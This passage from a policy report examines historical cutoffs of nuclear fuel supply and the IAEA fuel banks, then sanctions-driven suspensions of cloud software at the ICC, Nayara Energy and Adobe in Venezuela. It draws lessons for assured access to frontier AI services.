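Canada's reactor had produced the plutonium for the Indian test, and Canada reacted faster than the United States. In December 1974 it demanded new safeguards conditions on all uranium contracts, including those already signed. It twice extended the deadline for customers to agree. At the end of 1976 it stopped shipments to those that had not, mainly Japan and the members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community.

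Canada wanted, among other things, to approve any reprocessing of its uranium and any transfer to a third country. Euratom could not easily agree, because material moved freely among its members. One of them was France, which had nuclear weapons, had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not accept the inspections. A West German utility lost its deliveries largely because of French policy. Papers Past's *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord* reported that West Germany was in difficulties because it needed its uranium by a certain date to send it to the Soviet Union for enrichment.

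The embargo tied up contracts worth more than $300 million and ended by early 1978. Japan accepted Canadian approval rights over reprocessing and transfers. Euratom's *Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (1978), an exchange of letters dated 16 January 1978, tightened safeguards but gave Canada only prior consultation on reprocessing and left the question of a veto for later. No power station lost output, and Canadian officials told Neff and Jacoby they had checked beforehand that none would.

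Canada's uranium companies had pressed for a settlement, and late in 1977 its trade minister was talking about "commercial realities". Lost revenue therefore helped to restrain a provider government, which fits the standard argument, but only after customers had gone without deliveries for about a year. This is a clearer case of wrongful cutoff than Tarapur, because the European and Japanese customers had not exploded a nuclear device, and Canada withheld uranium they had already contracted for because they would not accept new terms.

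The United States soon put Euratom under similar pressure. The 1978 Act gave Euratom until 10 April to agree to new talks or face a possible embargo. The Press (1978) reported that eight of the nine member states were willing to negotiate, but France objected that an agreement was already in force. Staff at the 1979 NRC briefing recalled that some fuel had been held up for three to four months.

### Iran's share in Eurodif

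Eurodif was a French-led uranium enrichment company whose other partners financed its plant in France and bought the output, but did not help run it. In 1974 the shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, which entitled Iran to buy 10% of the enriched uranium. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment.

The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that the new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. Iran wanted its loan back, and France wanted compensation. In 1986 France put its claims at $14 billion, including $9 billion for revenue lost because Iran refused to take its share of the uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The negotiations became linked to the fate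 of eight French hostages held in Lebanon by pro-Iranian militiamen. Under the settlement reached at the end of 1991, Iran received a total of $1.6 billion, including interest.

By then Iran had changed its mind and was asking for the uranium. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never delivered any uranium to Iran. Iran still had an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, because it owned 40% of a company that owned 25% of Eurodif. But *Statement by French Ministry of Foreign Affairs Spokesperson on Iran's Position* maintains that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no right to take enriched uranium.

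Iran has since cited the episode as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that it must enrich uranium for itself. The history supports this only weakly, because Iran was the first to withdraw, and in 1986 France was complaining that Iran would not accept the fuel. The refusal after 1991 is better evidence for Iran's case, although Western sanctions were already in force and, according to France, the contract had expired. The episode does show that owning a share in a plant does not guarantee a supply of fuel. French law alone governed Eurodif, and only France, as the host, had access to the technology. Partners in a jointly owned AI facility could face the same problem.

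### What buyers did about it

The European enrichment industry began before the United States came to be seen as an unreliable supplier. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco, a centrifuge enrichment company, in 1970, and Eurodif followed within three years. European utilities also began signing enrichment contracts with the Soviet Union in 1970. Neff and Jacoby trace the interest in these ventures partly to commerce, since European reactor makers competed with American firms whose government controlled the fuel. As late as March 1974, the AEC's Brussels office was reporting that Europeans had little interest in long-term American contracts.

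The closure strengthened an existing policy. GAO warned at the time that the closure might encourage new suppliers, which could reduce American influence over other countries' nuclear policies. In 1979 NRC staff described a growing European view that American policy was "erratic, disruptive and restrictive." *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law review article, concluded that the American monopoly might have eroded anyway but that Washington had hastened its end.

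The best evidence of buyers' motives comes from customers who left. By July 1979 utilities had cancelled American contracts for six German reactors and one Spanish reactor, worth about $1 billion. American enrichment was then $20 to $30 cheaper than European per separative work unit (the unit in which enrichment is sold), on a price of about $89. Voigt had spoken to the German utilities individually, and they were worried about getting their material out of the United States. One said it was legally liable if it failed to produce power. But Voigt also conceded that the German government had pressed them to buy from Urenco, and the Spanish orders went to Eurodif, in which Spain was a partner. The price difference therefore overstates what these buyers would willingly have paid for secure supply alone.

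Fear of a cutoff may have led South Africa to reject an American reactor bid. General Electric made the lowest bid in 1976 but lost to a French consortium. Neff and Jacoby suggest one possible reason is that the company could not easily guarantee fuel and components, given American licensing and a possible confrontation over South Africa's racial policies. They also report rumours, which France denied, that the French had promised to be lenient about safeguards.

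The evidence for these motives varies in strength. The utilities' worries were recorded in the years when they were choosing suppliers, but the source is an American official who was trying to win back their business. Iran had an interest in making its argument from Eurodif because it helped defend its nuclear programme.

### Ten years of talks

Governments tried twice to set up a system that would address these complaints. The first attempt was the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a technical study that Carter had called for. It ran from October 1977 to February 1980 and had no power to bind anyone. According to its closing communiqué, reprinted in the IAEA Bulletin, the study had identified ways to strengthen assurances of supply while minimising the risk of proliferation. It was also useful to governments that wanted to put off a decision. Canada and Euratom, for example, agreed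 to leave their dispute over vetoes until the year after the study ended.

In June 1980 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply, whose meetings about 50 states attended. The board asked it how to make supply more predictable "in accordance with mutually acceptable considerations of non-proliferation". The dispute was over that condition. Suppliers such as Canada and the United States wanted to be able to tighten their terms when the danger of proliferation changed. Buyers saw that freedom as the main reason supply was unpredictable.

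The committee's members agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus, which let either camp hold out. They listed topics for discussion without agreeing on them, and collected rival draft principles in a catalogue. One working group tried to merge the drafts while another studied emergency supplies. In the United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982), the committee reported substantial progress and "good prospects" for a document on principles. Its next session was to begin discussing how agreements could be revised, the question that Tarapur and the Canadian embargo had raised. The committee stopped work in 1987 without producing a binding scheme.

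Market conditions probably contributed. Yudin blames the failure of the multilateral proposals of the 1970s on Cold War tensions and the slowdown in nuclear power late in that decade. With fewer reactors on order and several enrichers competing for customers, a buyer worried about one supplier could go to another, so governments had less reason to accept a compromise on principles they disliked. The idea of an IAEA fuel bank returned only when interest in nuclear power revived.

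### How often supply has really failed

Many people in the industry would say that worry about fuel cutoffs is exaggerated. Bernard Gourley wrote in Georgia Tech's *The Nuclear Fuel Bank* (2007) that a disruption of fuel supply "has not transpired in reality yet". He adds that suppliers have apparently swapped equivalent amounts of fuel among themselves, so that one could keep up the appearance of an embargo without shutting down its customer's reactors.

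The licensing record gives this view some support. Two NRC commissioners, whose separate views accompany the memorandum by Bickwit, noted in March 1979 that the commission had considered more than a hundred major export applications and referred only one, for Tarapur, to the president. Most customers got their fuel, with paperwork and delay at worst.

Gourley's sentence is true if a disruption means that a reactor shut down for lack of fuel. None of the cases here shows such a shutdown, although Narasimha Rao complained that late shipments were making Tarapur difficult to run. The sentence is false if a disruption means that a supplier failed to deliver what it had contracted to a customer in good standing. Canada did this to several countries at once. The United States did it to India, unless India can be held in breach of a condition it never agreed to. Westinghouse did it, mostly to American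 utilities, when it cancelled contracts for purely commercial reasons. The order-book closure and Eurodif are poor counterexamples to Gourley's sentence, because the AEC refused new business and Eurodif's customer had cancelled.

Reactors kept running through these failures largely because nuclear fuel takes so long to produce. A new batch takes more than twenty months, so a missed delivery of natural uranium would not reduce electricity output for nearly two years. Neff and Jacoby estimated that, with the stocks governments and utilities held, most major nuclear countries could have kept going for three to six years after losing all their uranium supplies. Canada and its customers could therefore argue for a year while the reactors kept running. A ministry that uses an AI model on a foreign company's servers would have to argue without the service.

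## Nuclear fuel banks and the states that opposed them

In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called for a new approach to uranium enrichment and reprocessing. He later set out three steps. Customers would first get guaranteed fuel, then all new plants would come under multilateral control, and finally governments would convert existing plants to multilateral control too. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the agency's work on fuel assurances until 2012, counts some 12 proposals over the next four years. Three of the more modest ones, from Russia, Britain and the United States, took effect in 2010 and 2011. A fourth, the IAEA's own fuel bank, won approval in December 2010 but did not open until 2019. The British scheme is a promise about export licences. The other three are reserves of low-enriched uranium, the material used to make fuel for most power reactors.

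In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed a bargain close to the one now under discussion for frontier AI. Exporters would guarantee nuclear fuel at a reasonable price to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, and would refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any state without a working plant. A group of six supplier countries and the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, included similar conditions in their own proposals. Many of the intended customers objected, and they also distrusted later proposals that had no such condition.

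### What the customers objected to

Yudin wrote his study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, largely to explain these objections. He reprinted two statements from the objectors: a March 2009 speech by Leslie Gumbi, South Africa's ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, and a joint statement made at the IAEA that June by China and the G-77, a bloc of developing countries.

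Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. The treaty recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which includes enriching uranium for fuel. It already treats five states differently because they had nuclear weapons first, and many members thought that limiting enrichment to the states that already had the technology would add a second inequality. Gumbi objected to the presumption that only some states could safely hold sensitive technology.

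Gumbi also warned of a cartel. Four companies held about 97% of the international enrichment market at the time. He quoted two researchers who asked why a few countries should keep the business to themselves if selling nuclear fuel is profitable, and why they are so keen to keep it if it isn't. The suppliers would answer that an enrichment plant can make bomb material whether or not it is profitable. Yudin adds that existing and planned plants could meet demand for two decades. But he also points out that Bush's plan partly defeated itself, because it would have limited the number of suppliers, and customers who want cheap and reliable fuel are better off with more of them.

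The G-77 complained more specifically that politics could affect a state's access. A state could use the proposed reserves only if the IAEA's Board of Governors was not considering a specific report on that state's safeguards. The G-77 argued that some of these reports had merely responded to allegations and that others had asked states to do more than the law required. A state could therefore lose its access before anyone had established that it had done anything wrong.

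It was also unclear whether a country that had been cut off would ever receive the uranium. The reserves were for political cutoffs, not commercial failures, so a government that had stopped deliveries could blame a technical or commercial problem. It might then use its influence inside the IAEA to stop the release.

Yudin thought political cutoffs were too rare to justify so much suspicion. He describes only two, the American response to India's nuclear test and France's refusal to supply Iran from Eurodif, and leaves out Canada's embargo on Japan and Euratom. He still concluded that distrust between suppliers and customers was the main obstacle, and that those making the proposals had failed to consult the states they hoped to attract.

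In June 2009 the Board's 35 member states had three proposals before them: a bank owned by the IAEA, a Russian reserve, and a German plan for an enrichment plant on territory placed under the agency's control. Donors had already pledged the money for the IAEA bank. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, had offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if others gave $100 million, and by May 2009 they had. The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million.

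The G-77 and China replied that the Board could not yet make any decision or recommendation, and that it was premature even to let the agency accept the pledges. Some members would not discuss the two reserves at all. In 2010, *An Uncertain Future for International Fuel Banks*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, still described the IAEA bank as stalled and called the developing states' concerns justifiable.

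### What changed by December 2010

The Board approved the Russian reserve in November 2009 and the IAEA bank on 3 December 2010. The most important concession was that no state had to renounce enrichment, but this cannot fully explain the approvals. The World Nuclear Association had dropped its condition by March 2009, and when the Board refused to proceed that June, the texts for both reserves already included a promise that users could keep or develop their own fuel industry. The objectors evidently wanted more than a promise in a proposal. In December 2010 the Board and the member states put on record that the bank would add to treaty rights and would not limit anyone's choice of technology.

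The reserves' other conditions were also light. Neither required an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared nuclear activity. The British government had wanted to require one in its own scheme but dropped the condition before the Board approved it in March 2011. Neither reserve drew on the IAEA's regular budget.

Harvey's *From Theory to Reality* attributes the approvals to overlapping interests. Fourteen of the Board's members belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, and many of the movement's members wanted as few conditions as possible. The supporters wanted as many states as possible to rely on the fuel market, and strict conditions would have kept out the states they hoped to persuade. The G-77 did not get everything it wanted, since both reserves and the British scheme kept the rule that excludes a state with a safeguards issue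 before the Board.

Supporters of the fuel banks won agreement only by dropping the exchange Bush had proposed, in which states would give up enrichment in return for a reliable fuel supply. A state can now build an enrichment plant and still be eligible for the bank. The fuel banks are therefore a weaker precedent for the AI bargain than they first appear. They show that suppliers will insure customers who give up nothing, but no customer has had to choose between that insurance and a national programme.

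### Who owns the fuel and who can block it

| Scheme | Owner of the uranium | Who decides on release | Who could still block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian reserve at Angarsk, 2010 | Russia, until release | The IAEA's Director General | Russia, which must license and deliver the uranium |
| IAEA bank in Kazakhstan, approved 2010, open since 2019 | The IAEA | The IAEA's Director General | Kazakhstan or a transit country, by breaking its agreement |
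| American Assured Fuel Supply, 2011 | The US government | The US government | The US government |
| British Nuclear Fuel Assurance, 2011 | No reserve; enrichment companies supply the customer | The Director General certifies the customer, and the supplier government licenses the export | The supplier government, by breaking its promise |

The Angarsk reserve holds 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants work with. Harvey equates this to two full loads for a typical large reactor. Russia pays for the storage and has agreed to deliver uranium, with the necessary export licences, if the IAEA's Director General asks for it. The IAEA then briefly owns the uranium before passing it to the customer, who pays the market price. Russia formally has no say in who gets the uranium, but because it is stored in Siberia, a customer that had fallen out with Russia would still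 depend on Russia to ship it.

The American reserve consists of surplus weapons uranium that the United States diluted for use in reactors. It could help a customer if another supplier failed to deliver, but it would not protect a customer that the United States itself decided to cut off.

Under the British scheme, a supplier government promises in advance to let its enrichment companies supply any customer the Director General certifies as meeting the conditions. Harvey concedes that the government could still refuse and that no court would penalise it, but refusing a certified customer would open it to the accusation of acting for purely political reasons. A certificate from a neutral body would also help other customers tell a wrongful cutoff from a justified one, and it costs very little.

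### Drawing on the IAEA bank

If a government orders its enrichment company to stop supplying a power station abroad, the customer state can turn to the IAEA bank once the supply has failed. At the signing of the host agreement, IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano described the bank as a last resort for an "unforeseen, non-commercial disruption". The customer must also be unable to get uranium on the open market, from another government or in any other way. Because several enrichers compete for business, few customers would meet this condition.

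The Director General then checks that the state has a comprehensive (full-scope) safeguards agreement, which India had refused. The IAEA must also have found no diversion of declared material in its latest annual report, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue involving the state. Harvey thinks these criteria are reasonably objective, because a majority of the Board could dismiss a spurious accusation. That would be less reassuring to a state with few allies on the Board.

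If the state passes, it signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of replacing the uranium. It may use the material only to make fuel for the power station that lost its supply. It needs the agency's agreement to enrich the uranium further, re-export it or reprocess the spent fuel. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any national export controls or the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main association of exporting states. Harvey calls the required standards very basic. Both descriptions seem fair, since the terms closely restrict one batch of uranium but place almost no requirements on the rest of the country's nuclear programme.

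The uranium is at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Öskemen, Kazakhstan, which is landlocked. According to Rauf, the customer takes ownership at the plant and is responsible for transport and liability from there. The nearest port is St Petersburg, several thousand kilometres away by rail across Russia. The IAEA must give Kazakhstan a list of the property it plans to export at least 90 days ahead and details of the route at least 30 days ahead. The uranium could therefore take three months to leave the country even if nobody opposed its release.

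### Consent rights, the host state and the route

Suppliers of nuclear material often keep a consent right, which is the power to approve or refuse later transfers. Canada demanded this right in its embargo of 1977. If the IAEA bought uranium on those terms, the seller's government could veto its release, and the bank would fail when it was needed.

ElBaradei announced in 2009 that the IAEA would buy only from sellers who attached no conflicting conditions. Some supplier states later argued that the agency would have to respect their usual rights, known as "flags". The agency's staff refused and pointed out that Russia had already let the agency pass on uranium from Angarsk under the agency's own criteria. The model supply agreement nevertheless contains a clause about the agency's obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. A 2012 internal note recorded that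 the staff would interpret any such obligation so that the agency could still supply every eligible state, but a supplier government could read the clause differently. The agency eventually bought the uranium from Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state nuclear company, and Orano of France. The dispute will be tested only when the bank has a customer that one of the sellers' governments dislikes.

Negotiations with Kazakhstan took nearly three and a half years, which Rauf blames on the IAEA's demands and both sides' inexperience. They signed the host-state agreement on 27 August 2015. Its text appears in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016). Kazakhstan rents the store to the agency for one euro a year and pays most of the running costs of storage. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan may not search, requisition, confiscate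 or expropriate it by executive order, court ruling or new legislation. Import and export bans do not apply to it. India had no such protection against new legislation at Tarapur.

The agreement also requires Kazakhstan to pay for moving the bank abroad if its breach forces the IAEA to do so. Three arbitrators would settle disputes, and if either side failed to appoint one within six months of the other's appointment, the President of the International Court of Justice could do so. These terms would not physically stop a government that controls the site from blocking access. But Kazakhstan would gain little from doing that, because in most disputes over supply it would be neither the supplier nor the customer.

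On 18 June 2015 the IAEA and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, signed a transit agreement that requires Rosatom to ensure timely passage, free of interference, restrictions and taxes. Rosatom also had almost half of the world's enrichment capacity when Yudin wrote. A customer cut off by Russia would therefore need Russia's cooperation to receive replacement uranium, unless the uranium travelled by the Chinese rail route that was apparently under consideration in 2015. The transit agreement covers uranium that the IAEA owns. If ownership passes to the customer at the plant, as Rauf expected, it is unclear whether the protection continues.

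The host-state agreement came into force on 31 January 2017 for ten years. It renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives notice at least a year before the term ends. The deadline for the first term passed in January 2026, and there seems to be no public record of a notice. In May 2026 Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed a plan for nuclear cooperation up to 2036, according to Interfax's *Kazakhstan, IAEA sign roadmap for long-term nuclear cooperation through 2036* (2026), which suggests that neither wants to leave. Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reports that a team of IAEA staff and outside experts reviewed the bank's safety and security in September 2025, recommended some improvements and was pleased with how it was working.

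### What the reserves have achieved

The IAEA bank opened on 10 December 2019, nine years after the Board approved it. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and representatives of the plant that stores it told reporters that nobody had requested any since the opening, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. No later release from this bank or from the Russian and American reserves appears to be on record.

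Ninety tonnes is about three reloads, the batches of fresh fuel that reactors take on at intervals. The market supplies more than 380 reloads a year, so the bank holds less than 1% of annual demand. The Board deliberately kept it small to avoid disturbing the market. The bank could help one customer with a few reactors through one cutoff, but it could do very little for a country with a large fleet, or if several suppliers stopped deliveries together.

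No state has clearly given up enrichment because of a reserve. The United Arab Emirates, one of the bank's donors, gave it up in a 2009 agreement with the United States, but it did so in return for nuclear cooperation and before any of the reserves existed. Iran continued enriching. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear* reports that negotiators still have to settle what happens to Iran's stockpile, and that Kazakhstan has been mentioned as a possible custodian.

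John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, argued in 2009 that countries that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty can already buy fuel, and that governments that want a weapons option will dismiss any assurance as unreliable. "Whose behaviour then will the fuel bank change?" he asked. Most likely, it would be that of a government that wants nuclear power, has no interest in weapons and is nervous about its supplier. Harvey expected the reserves to reassure such states. But cost gives them only a weak reason not to enrich their own uranium. Fuel makes up a few per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a state can enrich uranium inefficiently for its own reactors without raising its power bills much.

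The lack of requests is weak evidence for either side. A reserve of last resort should stay full as long as the market works. The bank might even have prevented a cutoff, if a supplier saw that stopping deliveries would achieve nothing, although nobody has produced an example. Customers may also not trust the bank. Better evidence would be a government's decision to shelve an enrichment plant, with the bank given as a reason, or records showing that a supplier considered a cutoff and decided against it.

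There is some evidence of distrust. Ta (2012) wrote that customers would have to renounce enrichment to use a fuel bank, then published a correction. Most of the people he had met at seminars on the subject in the developing world also believed this, two years after the IAEA Board had ruled out such a condition. He suspected that they had felt pressure from suppliers over enrichment too often to trust suppliers' written assurances. He was not fully reassured himself, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group had tightened its guidelines on enrichment technology the year before, many people in Washington wanted every new partner to accept the Emirates' terms, and he saw no guarantee that the IAEA would stay independent. Such widespread misunderstanding may help explain why the banks have had so little visible effect.

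### Uranium is not yet fuel

The G-77 had also complained that a reactor cannot burn what the banks store. Reactors need fuel assemblies, which are bundles of rods filled with uranium pellets. Each assembly is built for a particular reactor design, and the manufacturer often owns the design. Making and delivering assemblies usually takes 12 to 18 months, so a customer without spares could have to shut down its reactor even if a bank approved its request immediately.

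Yudin accepted the point but defended the decision to start with uranium. There were 34 fuel factories in 18 countries, compared with 13 large enrichment plants in nine, and any state could build a fuel factory without alarming its neighbours. That is a good argument if the aim is to stop the spread of bomb-making technology, but a weaker one for a customer worried about a cutoff, who needs a factory that can make assemblies for its own reactors. Japan had proposed in 2006 that the IAEA keep a register of spare capacity at every stage up to fuel fabrication and match it to states that needed it, but the proposal never took effect.

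Russian-built reactors show how much the omission matters. Helmeci and Goldman (2025), in *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance*, argue that a supplier's strongest hold over its customers comes from fuel assemblies. Russia's main reactor type, the VVER, uses hexagonal assemblies. The American company Westinghouse began developing a substitute in the 1990s. Ukraine loaded a trial set in 2005 and received a larger order in 2009, but did not stop buying Russian fuel until 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Bulgaria, Finland and the Czech Republic could sign with Westinghouse within the year because the design work was already done. The French company Framatome started only in 2018. When Helmeci and Goldman wrote, it still could not make these assemblies independently and might have to rely on Russian licences and a joint factory with a Rosatom subsidiary.

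The uranium in Kazakhstan would have been little use to any of these customers without a factory to make it into the right fuel assemblies, much as a stored copy of a model's weights is little use to a state without suitable chips. The customers were also leaving their Russian supplier by choice, a case the bank does not cover. The problem is growing, because Russia has 25 VVERs due to start up before 2030, more than half of them in India, Bangladesh, Egypt, Türkiye and Slovakia, and China is preparing to export reactors of its own design.

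Helmeci and Goldman want the United States and its allies to maintain the designs and skills to make a limited number of fuel assemblies and expand production in a crisis. They do not propose a stockpile, and they stop short of building enough capacity to fuel every new Russian and Chinese reactor because that would be prohibitively expensive. Westinghouse's experience suggests that the market alone will not sustain such an alternative. Its early customers in Finland and the Czech Republic went back to Russian fuel for a time. The company shelved one of its designs after losing two bids in Finland in 2007, and work on it resumed in 2015 with €2 million from the European Union.

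## Software and cloud services stopped by sanctions

Buyers of cloud software have much less time to argue with a supplier than buyers of nuclear fuel had, because the software runs on the provider's computers. In most cases so far, a government put a person, a company or a country under sanctions without directly ordering software companies to close accounts. The software companies worked out for themselves what they had to stop.

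### From a sanctions list to a closed account

American sanctions usually start with a list kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). When OFAC adds a name, American people and companies must freeze any of that party's property they hold and may no longer supply it with goods or services, whatever their contracts say. OFAC also treats a company as listed if listed parties own at least half of it. European Union listings have a similar effect on European companies and citizens, and on business that foreign companies do inside the Union. A government can also forbid a type of service to a whole country.

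According to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an American organisation that serves a listed person faces a maximum criminal penalty of twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine, and civil fines are also possible. Exceptions are made through licences. A general licence allows everyone to carry out a certain type of transaction, while a specific licence allows one applicant to carry out the transaction it requested. OFAC can withdraw either kind.

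Companies often stop more services than the law requires, which is known as overcompliance. Vague rules encourage this. Zoé Paris, who works for a coalition of groups supporting the International Criminal Court, says she and her colleagues ask themselves every day what "material support" and "providing services" mean. Suppose a customer brings in a profit of $100,000 a year, and a violation would cost the company $1 million. The company is better off dropping the customer if it sees more than a one-in-ten chance that continuing is illegal. A sudden stop may cost the customer far more than $1 million, but the company leaves that loss out of its calculation unless the customer can sue.

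### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that allowed sanctions on its staff, and the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. It later sanctioned others for work on the court's Palestine and Afghanistan investigations. Within three weeks of the order, *Artificial Sanctions* (Thorne, 2025) examined how it might affect the court's use of AI and digital evidence.

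In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his email and could not use his bank accounts (*Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, PBS, 2025). He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, while the rest of the court kept its Microsoft accounts.

Microsoft has given several accounts of its part in this. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) referred to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services" but did not specify who disconnected him, and said it had never suspended its services to the court. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* cites the Belgian outlet DataNews for another version, in which Microsoft said the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton. By June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*,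 the company's lawyers had concluded that Microsoft only provides a technical platform, so customers must decide whether their sanctioned employees keep their accounts.

In February 2026, Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that ending Khan's service was the court's decision, "not Microsoft's", according to the transcript in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When an MP suggested that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction, he replied "We did", and added that the court switches its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register. The court has declined to comment, so it is unclear who closed the account. It is hard to believe that either Microsoft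 or the court would have closed it without the sanction.

If the lawyers' answer holds, it could help other customers, because a customer that controls its own accounts can refuse to close one. But OFAC can reject that reading of the law, and Microsoft would then be the one facing the penalty.

Khan himself had little recourse. A listed person can ask OFAC to reconsider, but that means appealing to the government that imposed the sanction. Diplomacy probably did more for the court. In an email to a Dutch senator, Microsoft (2025) wrote that the sanction had earlier been much broader, that the Dutch government had helped to narrow it, and that Microsoft had held similar talks in Washington. It said the narrower sanction allowed services to continue. Microsoft had an interest in describing itself as the court's defender, but part of its account is consistent with a note from the Dutch government's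 central IT office. CIO Rijk's *Kamervragen betreffende de rol van Microsoft bij Amerikaanse sancties* (2025) mentions continuing talks with the United States to limit the effects and contacts with businesses to prevent overcompliance.

The court relied on American companies for much more than email. In 2022 it had signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract for RelativityOne, a Chicago company's cloud service, which the prosecutor's office uses to store and analyse evidence. From 2023 the office kept its electronic evidence in eVault, from a Boston company. Herman von Hebel, who became the court's registrar in 2013, recalls that nobody was discussing the nationality of suppliers then. After the sanctions, staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop serving the court. The prosecutor's work slowed for some months while lawyers and officials assessed the risks, but investigations went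 on.

On 31 October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source office suite. The German state wholly owns the supplier, ZenDiS, according to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025). Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* reports that the change covers about 1,800 workstations. Word processing and email are easier to replace than a specialised system for reviewing evidence, which openDesk does not provide. In 2026 the court was still working with Microsoft, and outsiders could not tell how far the move had progressed.

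Choosing European suppliers did not remove the risk either. In September 2026 the Dutch company ProcoliX, which had provided the International Criminal Court with cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts for fear of American sanctions, CNews reported in *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). A company in the Netherlands may still need American banks, software or customers, and it can lose them by serving a party that the United States has sanctioned.

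On 9 October 2026, the United States broadened its sanctions by listing the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. It had already sanctioned 17 people under the 2025 order, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a specialist blog. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, describes the move as a six-month ultimatum, which would expire in April 2027.

On the same day OFAC issued four general licences, one of them for telecommunications and enterprise software. According to Sputnik's *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026), this licence has no end date and allows American IT companies to keep supplying, developing and maintaining such software for the court. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying a Dutch newspaper's report, and the licence's title in OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) is consistent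 with that account. Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), a Finnish news report from November, states instead that the sanctions block Microsoft's services to the court. Without the licence, the listing would block them. A company could also choose to stop serving the court despite the licence.

If the licence works as Sputnik describes, the court now uses American software with the permission of a government that is trying to change the court's behaviour. A licence with no end date may last for years, but OFAC could also revoke it at any time. A State Department spokesperson said that Washington often grants such exemptions when they suit American economic and security interests. This statement supports the argument that governments care about their companies' sales, but an exemption gives the customer no right to the service.

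### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar in western India with about 8% of the country's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the European Union listed Nayara in its eighteenth package of sanctions over the war in Ukraine. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company.

Four days later Nayara's staff lost Outlook email and Teams, Microsoft's messaging and meeting service. Nayara complained that Microsoft had given no notice and had shut it out of its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full. It argued that an American company had no duty under American or Indian law to enforce a European sanction in India. That argument is good but incomplete, because Microsoft also does business in Europe and has subsidiaries there that must obey European law. Microsoft therefore had a reason to be cautious,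 even if it read the sanctions too broadly.

Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and on 28 July it asked the Delhi High Court to order the service restored. Microsoft restored it two days later, before the court ruled, and said it was discussing continued service with the European Commission. The case then closed. The interruption lasted about eight days.

Nayara's lawsuit is the best example here of a customer getting its service back by legal action, and it was far quicker than the uranium customers' suits against Westinghouse. Nayara could sue at home because Microsoft has a business in India that it would not want to endanger. The judge never had to rule, so the case set no precedent on whether an Indian court can make a provider disregard a foreign sanction. Microsoft may have restored service because of the lawsuit, bad publicity in a large market, or its own lawyers'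 second thoughts about European law. A customer in a small country with no Microsoft office to sue might have waited much longer.

Commentators in India cited the episode as an argument for domestic email and cloud services. Rediff's email was an adequate fallback for about a week because email services are much alike. A frontier AI model would be harder to replace because such models differ more from one another.

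### Venezuela and Russia

Adobe's plan to leave Venezuela shows how far overcompliance can go. In August 2019 an American executive order barred dealings with the Venezuelan government and froze its property, but did not target private citizens. On 7 October Adobe still told all its users in the country, including freelance designers and journalists, that it would deactivate their accounts on 28 October, which gave them three weeks to download their files. It first said that the order prevented it from paying refunds, then changed its mind. On 28 October it announced that the American government had granted it a licence to keep providing its design and document software. The users had had nobody to appeal to, because Adobe was the one that needed the licence.

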